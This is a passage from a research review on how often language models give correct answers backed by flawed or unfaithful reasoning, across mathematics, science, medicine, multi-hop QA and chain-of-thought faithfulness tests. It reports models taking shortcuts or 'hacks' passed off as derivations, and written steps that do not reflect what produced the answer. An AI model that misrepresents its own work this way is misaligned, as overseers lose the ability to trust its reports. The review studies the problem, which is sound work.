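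Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, forbidding shortcuts should have produced more sound solutions. That did happen on some olympiad-level problems. In mathematics, accuracy without hacks rose from 51.9% to 56.2% with the necessity prompt, and in chemistry the number of correct solutions without hacks rose from 22 to 27 of 42 with the guardrail prompt. On harder problems, accuracy without hacks stayed flat or fell, which fits their argument. But the models could easily decline a problem, and declining it doesn't show that they couldn't solve it.

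Some of the improvement could also be cosmetic. According to Ren and colleagues' analysis, their first judge tended to reward text that looked like a derivation, whether or not the model had done the essential work. A prompt that asks for a named method and labelled steps encourages that kind of text. Experts could determine how many hacks had gone by reading the solutions written under the new prompts, but Ren and colleagues relied on the panel.

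### Do newer versions take fewer shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within each model family, using 289 problems and one outside judge per family. The rates below are shares of all solutions. They can be compared only within a family because the judges differ in strictness.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Hacks among all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
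| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Hacking fell with every new version except Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy mostly rose at the same time, so hacking may have fallen partly because newer models got stuck less often.

The Opus 4.8 reversal looks much smaller among correct answers. In the main set of problems, Opus 4.8 had a hack rate of 38.2%, against 20.9% for Opus 4.7. But its additional hacks all ended in wrong answers, and it had 8.0 hacks credited as correct per 100 problems, against 8.9 for Opus 4.7. The flawed share of correct answers rose slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, because Opus 4.8 had fewer sound solutions. The looser voting rule for Opus 4.8 could explain a difference of that size.

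### Benchmarks that score each step

Several recent science benchmarks grade the working as well as the answer. *ChemArgus* (2026) describes earlier chemistry benchmarks as scoring only the final answer, which can show that a model is wrong but not where it went wrong. The newer scores help locate errors, but they rarely show what share of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Three judge models split each solution into key steps and scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0. The most accurate model, Grok-4.2, answered 33.7% of the problems correctly and had an average step score of 47.6%. Every model's step score was higher than its accuracy, because wrong solutions earn credit for their good steps.

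We can't tell from Grok-4.2's average step score of 47.6% how many of its correct answers had flawed working. If all its correct answers had perfect working, its wrong answers must have averaged about 21%. If its correct answers averaged only 80%, its wrong answers must have averaged about 31%. Xu and colleagues could resolve this by reporting step scores for correct answers separately.

Other benchmarks average in the same way. *Multi-Physics* (2025) reports the average fraction of correct steps over all questions, and *TriPhysBench* (2026) counts reasoning failures over all questions, including those with correct final answers. Ai and colleagues report that 21.6% of the steps in their four subjects were wrong and that knowledge gaps were more prominent in chemistry and biology. A single long failed solution can contribute dozens of wrong steps to such a figure.

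Some benchmarks compare the model's steps with a reference solution. SUPERChem, a set of 500 chemistry questions from Peking University, checks whether the model's working passes through the key points of an expert's solution. Low coverage of the reference points doesn't establish a flaw, because the model may have taken another valid route. *EngTrace* (2025) gives an engineering example in which a correct derivation skipped two of the three reference points and scored only one third. Correct numbers don't rule out a flaw either. In a second example, *EngTrace* deliberately misstates a rule but keeps the numbers that the correct rule would give. The solution passed every rule-based check, and only some of the judge models flagged the error.

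In *PHYRD* (2026), which covers theoretical physics research, a correct final formula isn't enough when the question asks for a derivation, but graders accept a different valid derivation. They disregard an intermediate error if the model explicitly corrects it, but count an unresolved contradiction in a required argument against the solution.

### Medicine

Recall is a shortcut when a problem asks for a derivation, but expert questions are often meant to test recall. An early version of Ren and colleagues' audit flagged 75.5% of the solutions to a set of knowledge questions, and they advise against using the audit on such subjects. In medicine, researchers instead check whether the model's facts and observations are correct and whether they support the diagnosis.

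*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five options. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine physicians checked the sections against the journal's official explanations.

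GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, while the physicians scored 77.8% without reference material and 95.2% with it. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers (about 60 of 169) had a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%.

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two pictures showed the same kind of lesion from different angles. In another, it chose the right diagnosis without giving a sound reason to rule out a similar-looking condition. The first flaw may have had little effect on the answer, but the second leaves a real gap in the argument.

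Strict grading probably explains some of the 35.5%. The physicians could label each section correct, partially correct or incorrect, and "partially correct" included minor omissions that didn't significantly affect the interpretation. Under the instructions, reasoning was "incorrect" only if it led to a wrong conclusion, so most of the flawed reasoning behind correct answers must have been labeled "partially correct".

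The study may also have undercounted flaws. Only one physician reviewed each question in the main analysis, and physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. If the weaker physicians missed flaws, the true share would be higher, but a comparison of nine specialties with different questions can't show this conclusively. When additional physicians checked 34 internal medicine cases, agreement was moderate on the images (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on the reasoning (0.70).

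A model can misread an image and still answer correctly because the text of a question often contains enough information. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images didn't help. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* reviews similar results. In one study it cites, accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% with written context, and the model frequently fabricated findings.

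A later study, *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), reports a more dramatic result but has much weaker evidence. It tested models on the records of patients with suspected rheumatoid arthritis. It reports that the best model was about 95% accurate, while experts found nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. Of the 160 patients, 85% had the disease, so a program that diagnosed it in everyone would be right 85% of the time.

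The experts rated explanations for only ten patients. In one set-up, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each diagnosed all ten correctly, and the experts rated four of each model's ten explanations as fully correct. The other 60% had flaws, some of them minor, and with so few patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In the printed prompts, the models are asked only for a diagnosis, so it is unclear when they wrote their explanations. Maharana and colleagues describe the 68% both as a share of the reasoning and as a share of the "reasoning tokens". *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports it as the share of reasoning traces with a clinically incorrect step, which is a different quantity.

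In the same survey, more recent medical models did better. About 90% of their reasoning steps agreed with established knowledge, but their reasoning typically covered only 70% to 80% of what it should have. Omissions were therefore more common than false statements. In a simple case, a model can leave out some of the evidence and still make the right diagnosis from the most obvious signs.

The way reasoning is checked can make flaws behind correct answers harder to find. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), a GPT model that was given the correct answer first labelled each step for factual errors. Human reviewers then checked every chain that ended in a wrong answer, but for correct answers they checked only a random sample of 100 questions. Errors the GPT model missed were therefore more likely to stay unlabelled when the final answer was right.

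### Software terminology

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge whether a technical definition was correct or incorrect and explain why. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by either deleting a phrase or replacing key words with related ones. For example, they removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter.

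For each model, they then read 50 correct verdicts on the true definitions and 50 on the false ones. They counted the reasoning as wrong if the model misunderstood the concept, made up a problem, or criticised something other than the planted error.

| Model | True definitions accepted | Wrong reasoning when correct | False definitions rejected | Wrong reasoning when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
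| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20% | 63.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.2% | 0% | 96.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 16% | 89.6% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 20% | 92.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16.3% | 16% | 96.2% | 12% |

These flawed shares are fairly low for a task where guessing would be right half the time. The clearest difference is between GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and with reasoning on. Both versions rejected almost the same proportion of false definitions, but 6 of the 50 explanations were wrong with reasoning off and none with reasoning on. For true definitions, the counts were 8 and 0. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The researchers could read only the final explanations, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden reasoning was equally sound.

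With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 also rejected 83.7% of the true definitions. When it wrongly rejected one, its explanation was wrong 86% of the time, usually because it had invented a fault. A model that rejects nearly everything will be right about nearly every false definition, and it can often name the planted error too. Its 12% rate of flawed reasoning on false definitions therefore doesn't show how often it invents faults in true ones.

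## How often does it happen in multi-hop question answering?

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop leads from Johansson to 1984, and the second from 1984 to the United States. 1984 is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts.

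Suppose a model writes that Johansson was born in 1996, that Atlanta hosted the 1996 Games, and that the answer is therefore the United States. She was born in 1984, twelve years earlier, but the answer is still correct because Los Angeles, which hosted the 1984 Games, is also in the United States. A model can therefore reach the correct answer from a false intermediate step even when it follows its own reasoning.

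If the model writes 1988, when the Games were in South Korea, but still answers "the United States", the answer must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. Johansson is American, so her name may have appeared near "United States" many times in the training data, and the model may have learned to associate the two directly.

### Questions that don't need every hop

Before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning, researchers already knew that question-answering systems could skip hops. Much of the early work used HotpotQA, which supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the necessary facts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a single-hop model that scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. This was comparable to the best multi-hop systems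 of the time. People who hadn't seen all the necessary paragraphs could still answer over 80% of the questions. One reason is that a question may ask for a specific type of entity, such as a year, when the paragraphs contain only one plausible candidate. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites a finding that only 27% of the questions required multi-hop reasoning.

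In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA questions into sub-questions. Several leading systems failed a large portion of the sub-questions even when they had answered the whole question correctly. This is an early finding similar to that of correct solutions with flawed steps, although these systems didn't write out steps that could be true or false.

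*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) formally defines the problem. A model's reasoning is disconnected if it doesn't use one of the facts to select and use the other. To test for this, the experimenter runs the model once without the first fact and once without the second, then combines the two outputs in some trivial way. If the combined output is still correct, the model didn't need to connect the facts. In the Olympics example, a model that answers "the United States" without access to Johansson's birth year may be reasoning this way.

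*MuSiQue* (2021), a later benchmark, makes such shortcuts harder by building each question from single-hop questions, where the answer to one appears in the next, and selecting combinations that require connected reasoning. *MoreHopQA* (2024) breaks questions down in a similar way to find the hop at which a language model fails. The five models it tested did well on the original multi-hop questions but worse when the questions had further steps.

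### Checking written steps against a knowledge graph

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) automatically checked written hops against Freebase, a knowledge graph with about 126 million facts. Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Greece, language spoken, Greek). The questions came from two public sets, CWQ (1,421 questions) and GrailQA (1,813), and about 90% of them need exactly two hops. Six models answered from memory.

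The procedure works like this:

1. The prompt contains five worked examples, so that the model writes numbered steps, usually with one fact in each, and then an answer.
2. For each step, a program retrieves the ten triples closest to it in meaning and picks the one with the best matching score.
3. If any step's best score is below 0.7, the program records a factual error.
4. If there is no factual error, the program checks coherence. Each triple must start from the entity at which the previous one ended.
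5. If the chain is coherent, the program compares the final answer with the reference.

A chain that passes every check counts as a valid path. Nguyen and colleagues call such a chain "faithful", but the method measures validity.

One score measures correct answers and another measures valid reasoning paths. Each is roughly a percentage of all questions, with a small adjustment for responses that the program couldn't parse or in which the model declined to answer. Because both scores have the same adjustment, dividing the gap between them by the answer score gives the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning.

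| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ gap | CWQ flawed share | GrailQA answers | GrailQA gap | GrailQA flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 11.3 | 31% | 16.4 | 14.2 | 87% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 13.1 | 40% | 13.4 | 11.7 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 13.0 | 32% | 18.8 | 16.7 | 89% |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 28.6 | 64% | 18.3 | 17.3 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 15.8 | 32% | 22.1 | 19.2 | 87% |
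| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 49.9 | 12.7 | 26% | 23.7 | 19.5 | 82% |

The average gap is almost the same on the two datasets, 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. But the models answered far fewer GrailQA questions correctly, so the gap there accounts for nearly all of their correct answers.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This mostly holds on GrailQA but not on CWQ, where ChatGPT, which they treat as the largest model, has a smaller gap than Qwen 7B. (OpenAI never confirmed ChatGPT's size.) A wider gap also doesn't imply a higher flawed share, and ChatGPT has the lowest flawed share on both datasets.

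They also conclude that models can recognise valid reasoning even when they don't write it. They showed each model a path and asked whether it was valid. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 75% to 93% on CWQ. But deliberately damaged paths accounted for three quarters of the score, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 75%. Llama 2 scored 78% while accepting only 19% of the valid paths. ChatGPT did much better, accepting 70% of the valid paths and rejecting at least 93% of each type of damaged path. The conclusion is reasonable for ChatGPT but not for all six models.

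### How often does the checker reject a good chain?

The matching score is the average of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m + h + t}{3}$$

Here m is the similarity in meaning between the step and the triple, and h and t measure how closely the triple's two names match words in the step. If both names appear exactly, h and t are 1, and m only needs to be 0.1 for the score to reach 0.7. A step that names the right two entities but states the wrong relation between them could therefore pass. If one name has no match at all, the score can't exceed 0.67, even if the step means the same thing as the triple.

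One of the printed examples shows how a true statement can be recorded as a factual error. A model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The closest triple listed Easton, a town in Connecticut, but the match scored only 0.57, so the program would record an error. The reference answer was also Easton, so this chain didn't count as a correct answer and couldn't raise the flawed share. However, the same mismatch in an intermediate step could raise it if the chain's final answer were correct.

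The graph was also much less complete than Freebase, because Nguyen and colleagues reduced its size by keeping only the facts returned by the reference queries for the questions. If a model took a different valid route, the graph would often have had no matching triples. For instance, the reference path for Justin Bieber's brother goes through his father, Jeremy Bieber, to Jaxon Bieber. A model could correctly write that Jaxon is Justin's half-brother, but the program can't confirm it if the reduced graph has no sibling link.

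Two doctoral students checked the method on 100 of ChatGPT's chains from CWQ. The program flagged 96% of the chains they considered invalid and passed 84% of those they considered valid. Adjusting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces ChatGPT's flawed share from 26% to about 12%. The 84% is imprecise because it is based on only about 50 valid chains, and that uncertainty alone allows a corrected share anywhere from 0% to about 20%.

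The sensitivity is probably too high for flawed chains with correct answers, because many of the invalid chains must have had wrong answers, which the program can catch by comparing the answers alone. If it caught only 70% of the flawed chains with correct answers, the corrected share would be about 17%. But the students judged the chains against the same reference paths, so they would also have rejected some valid alternatives, and their judgments can't be used to estimate how much the incomplete graph inflates the count.

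The same correction would leave ChatGPT's GrailQA share almost unchanged, at 83%. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't have people check any GrailQA chains, so the very high shares there could mean either that the models usually reached correct answers without valid steps or that the program often failed to match valid steps to the graph.

A correctly flagged chain may still contain no false statements. ChatGPT was asked for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was used. It wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country that used it, and answered "Brazilian real". Both steps are true, and the bridge, Brazil, is correct. The program matched both steps to the same triple and marked the reasoning as incorrect. The chain leaves out the second hop, that Brazil now uses the real, but most readers would consider this minor.

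### Answers without a written bridge

ChatGPT presumably recalled the correct fact from memory without writing it down first. If models can do this for whole chains of facts, a correct answer that follows a wrong intermediate fact isn't necessarily luck.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden recall of this kind. One of their prompts asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which requires the model to identify Stevie Wonder, the "bridge" between the two hops. They found strong evidence of both hops for certain types of question. On average, they found substantial evidence that models recalled the bridge but only moderate evidence that they then used it.

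Their later study tested whether models could answer correctly without writing the bridge when they had no easy shortcut. Yang and colleagues wrote 7,232 two-hop queries and took several precautions:

- They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed any query whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document.
- They excluded queries that a model could still answer after they had replaced the specific name with something like "the person".
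- They told instruction-trained models not to write intermediate reasoning, and excluded responses that contained the bridge anyway.
- They counted only cases in which the model knew both facts separately.

When the 41 models couldn't write out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, answering 8.4% of the remaining queries correctly. GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. The models usually had the necessary facts but rarely combined them correctly without writing.

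Accuracy varied greatly with the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, Claude answered 82.6% of queries correctly and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, the figures were only 6.7% and 5.7%. The average is low largely because year bridges make up 96% of the dataset. The country results come from at most 166 queries, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

This affects how to interpret a correct answer that follows a wrong or missing hop. If the bridge is a country, the model may well have found the answer without writing the bridge, and a mistake in the written bridge may have little effect. If the bridge is a year and there is no shortcut, the model probably needed to write the year, so a correct answer after a wrong year is more likely to be a coincidence, as with 1996 and the Olympics. If models made written mistakes equally often on both kinds of question, the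 share of correct answers with flawed reasoning should therefore be higher for country bridges.

Ordinary benchmarks don't remove shortcuts. When Yang and colleagues built a comparison set without their precautions, models answered about three times as many queries correctly without writing the bridge entity. For 85% of the queries in an older dataset they examined, the starting entity and the answer appeared together in a public training corpus. Many correct answers on such benchmarks could therefore come from memorised associations.

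Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models may know more answers without needing to reason. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at combining facts internally, but this doesn't rule out the suggestion. A larger model could still have memorised more direct associations, which the precautions were designed to exclude. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may combine facts better.

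### Reasoning models that take extra hops

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 1,080 responses from models that write out long reasoning before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each included 10 or 20 paragraphs, so the models could look up the facts instead of recalling them.

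In this study, a hop is a move to a new document. The annotators compared the number of hops in each response with the number in the reference solution and checked whether the hops were correct. An earlier version of the scheme had only four labels, including "faulty", and annotators had trouble applying them consistently. Agreement improved after the researchers defined a hop precisely.

The most common deviation was taking too many hops. Yadav and colleagues separate irrelevant hops that come after the required ones from those that come earlier. A response with irrelevant hops at the end can still be sound, because the necessary argument is already complete. Responses with earlier irrelevant hops are harder to classify, because in some of them the required hops were also incomplete or wrong.

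The study therefore doesn't provide a flawed share, but its results do give a lower bound on a broader quantity. If a model answers a fraction A of questions correctly and has fully correct hops on a fraction F, the share of its correct answers with some deviation is at least

$$\frac{A - F}{A}$$

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models answered almost every question correctly but had fully correct hops in only around 80% of responses, so at least about a fifth of their correct answers must have had extra, missing or wrong hops. On MuSiQue, the larger models still answered relatively well but had fully correct hops in only 45% to 65% of responses. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap between how often its answers were correct and how often its hops were.

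This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that correct answers came almost exclusively from responses with fully correct hops. The claim could still be roughly true if it refers only to wrong hops, since responses with the right number of hops but some errors rarely ended in a correct answer. If so, most of the deviations behind correct answers were unnecessary hops, and strict grading would explain them better than unsound reasoning would.

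The paper's claims about overthinking, meaning repetition and unnecessary detail, have a similar problem. Yadav and colleagues say that overthinking almost always led to a wrong answer on the two easier datasets. But they found it in 19% to 41% of responses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where nearly all the answers were right. They may have meant that most *wrong* answers involved overthinking, which would fit those figures.

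Deviations became more common on questions that needed more hops. The smallest Llama model had fully correct hops on 53% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The four-hop percentages for the different models are consistent with a sample of only 11 questions, so the 9% probably represents a single response.

Yadav and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4.1-mini. Its labels matched the human annotators' for up to 93% of a given model's responses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but for only 47% to 78% on MuSiQue. Using it to label more responses would therefore give the least reliable counts on the questions where deviations are most common.

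### When the facts change but the answer doesn't

Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, looked more directly at false facts behind correct answers. In their illustration, a model is asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino directed an Academy Award winner first. It gives 1980 as the year of Kurosawa's first award, while the reference gives 1951. The answer is Kurosawa either way, because Tarantino's first was in 1994.

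The main experiment used 1,000 Japanese multi-hop questions. GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4 were told to write each supporting fact as a triple before answering. GPT-4.1 then compared the triples with reference facts, and its verdicts on them agreed with a human's 93% to 95% of the time.

Ishii and colleagues tried to detect flawed-but-correct solutions without using the references. They sampled ten responses to each question, counted how often each supporting fact recurred, and used the lowest count as a warning sign. This method scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Counting how often the final answer recurred did worse, at 0.53 to 0.65.

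Phi-4's flawed-but-correct solutions clustered on questions where its answer stayed the same across attempts but at least one fact changed. This pattern could mean either that the model had memorised the answer and was making up post-hoc support for it, or that it reasoned from a wrong fact that happened not to affect the answer. On the Kurosawa question, for example, a model that hadn't memorised the answer could write 1951, 1980 and 1990 in three attempts, compare each year properly with 1994, and answer "Kurosawa" every time.

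Some false facts also appeared in all ten responses, and Ishii and colleagues examined 90 of them. About half were numbers or dates close to the truth, such as 1873 instead of 1871. Another 38% confused similar entities, and 10% copied a value from the question. The researchers selected these facts whether or not the final answer was correct, so the percentages aren't specific to correct answers with flawed reasoning. Still, a date that is off by two years will often not change the result of a comparison.

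### Why wrong steps matter less than in mathematics

A model can answer some multi-hop questions correctly despite almost any mistake about an intermediate fact. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, the question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. One director is Spanish and the other is British, so the answer is no. A model that called the Spanish director Mexican, Italian or Japanese would still be right, and it would get the answer wrong only if it called him British.

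The number of possible answers makes a large difference even if errors are random. Suppose 30% of a model's chains contain a wrong fact that makes the answer no better than a random choice, and the other 70% are sound. The table shows the flawed share for three types of question. For the Olympics question, suppose also that the model picks a wrong year at random from the other 19 Summer Games between 1948 and 2024, of which only Atlanta was in the United States.

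| Question | Chance that a flawed chain succeeds | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two people was born first? | 1 in 2 | 18% |
| Which country hosted the Games in Johansson's birth year? | 1 in 19 | 2% |
| AIME problem with an answer from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04% |

If 18% of correct answers to comparison questions rested on flawed reasoning, ordinary factual mistakes would be enough to explain it. The expected share would be even higher if the wrong dates were close to the true ones, because such dates are more likely than random ones to keep the order, and so the final answer, correct.

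Some multi-hop questions have more possible answers. The examples in Nguyen and colleagues' paper ask for languages, currencies and places, which a model would rarely get right by choosing at random. Memory is a more likely explanation for those correct answers, because they are often well-known facts. A model can recall that Brazil uses the real whether or not it has written a valid path to that answer. In mathematics, a model can usually recall the answer only if it has seen the problem or a similar one before.

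## Did the written steps produce the answer?

A model that has memorized Brazil's currency can write out reasoning steps without using them, and a reader usually can't tell. Researchers therefore alter the chain of thought or the prompt and check whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a chain necessary if altering it changes the answer, and points out that transcripts alone can't show whether a chain is necessary.

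### Four tests on one triangle

Suppose a model writes out its steps and correctly concludes that a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. There are four common ways to test whether it relied on those steps.

Truncation means cutting the working short and asking for the answer. If the model still answers 30 when cut off before it computes the third side, it didn't need to write the remaining steps. It may already have had the answer, or it may have done the missing calculation internally, in which case the original steps could still describe that calculation accurately. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because truncation removes information as well as reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models trained with two rewards based on removing steps wrote only 350 and 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 under a reward for correct answers, and that a smaller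 proportion of their steps was informative.

The experimenter can also insert a mistake, such as 25 + 144 = 196, and let the model continue. A model that uses this line will get 14 cm for the third side and 31 cm for the perimeter. If it answers 30 cm, the correct perimeter, it may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and used the right number without saying so. The text can be identical in both cases. Some models correct the mistake openly, which doesn't suggest that they ignore their written steps.

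It is unclear how often models silently correct their own mistakes. Barez and colleagues say that silently corrected errors are frequent in multi-step mathematics, citing *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). But Arcuschin and colleagues report finding no such cases except where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

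In a filler test, the experimenter replaces the whole chain with dots. If the model still answers 30, it can solve the problem without readable steps. It may still have used the steps when it had them, just as someone who can add 36 and 59 mentally may choose to do it on paper. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to equate an unchanged answer with an unfaithful chain. When the model strongly favoured one answer beforehand, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without a chain, but unfaithful chains were more common when its preference was weak.

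The fourth test plants a hint in the prompt, such as the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", which Barez and colleagues suggest. If the model switches from 30 to 32 without mentioning the hint, its written steps omit something that affected the answer. If it still answers 30, the hint had no visible effect, and the test reveals little about the steps. The result is even harder to interpret when the hint is correct and the model would have answered 30 anyway, because the answer is the same whether or not the model used the hint.

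All four tests compare a model's outputs with each other and don't observe the computation that produced them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) examines whether such tests measure faithfulness or only self-consistency.

### Early results from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and compared the model's answer with its answer after the full chain. In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model write the rest again.

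The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where they cut or damaged the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
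| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On ARC Easy, the model did equally well without its chains. On AQuA, it did only slightly better than chance without a chain, and the written steps influenced its answers much more than on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the chains often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so they must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones almost as often as they corrected wrong ones.

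Lanham and colleagues didn't report separate results for correct and wrong answers. Nearly all the unchanged answers on ARC Easy must have been correct, since the model got 96% right. On AQuA, most of the original answers were wrong, so the figures there are weak evidence about correct answers.

Multiple choice can also hide the effect of a mistake. In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have wrongly suggested that it ignored the mistake.

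Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the chain's benefit. Lanham and colleagues also removed the chain completely and measured how often the answer changed in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, it changed more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the chain affected the answer less when the model was larger or the sums were easier. A model seems to rely more on its written steps when it can't easily get the answer without them.

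### Do steps matter more on harder problems?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three newer but small models. They changed one step in a solution, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They started only from solutions with correct answers, so an unchanged answer in their study is always correct.

The table shows how often the model gave a wrong answer after the edit, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

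| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On GSM8K, Gemma recovered the correct answer from 96% of the damaged chains. The written steps mattered more for Gemma and Llama on the sets where these models were less accurate. The edits also differed between sets, with changed numbers on GSM8K and false statements on the others. That difference doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma's error rate was 64.5% when Jia and Mu changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems.

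Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often the inserted mistakes led to wrong answers. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was close to Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard, but the mistakes caused wrong answers about three times as often in Gemma's case. Some of those wrong answers may be ordinary failures, because any edit could make a model fail a problem it had barely solved. Comparing each inserted mistake with a harmless rewording of the same step would help separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of changing the text.

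The increase with difficulty is probably also smaller than the table suggests. When people labelled a random sample, the rates for Gemma were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. Automatic labelling of the same BIG-Bench Hard sample gave 44%, largely because it marked some correct answers as wrong.

Jia and Mu also tried to separate models that silently bypassed the mistake from those that corrected it openly. The share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge model's instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of 500 cases and found more silent bypasses than the main judge did. But they couldn't tell whether a silent model had ignored the mistake or corrected it internally.

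Models may also recover more easily from an inserted mistake than from one of their own. The experimenters insert the mistake into a solution that the model had got right, so the model could clearly do that step. A mistake that the model makes itself may come from a gap in its knowledge, which would make it harder to correct. Gemma's 96% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary flawed solution reaches the correct answer.

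### Long working in reasoning models

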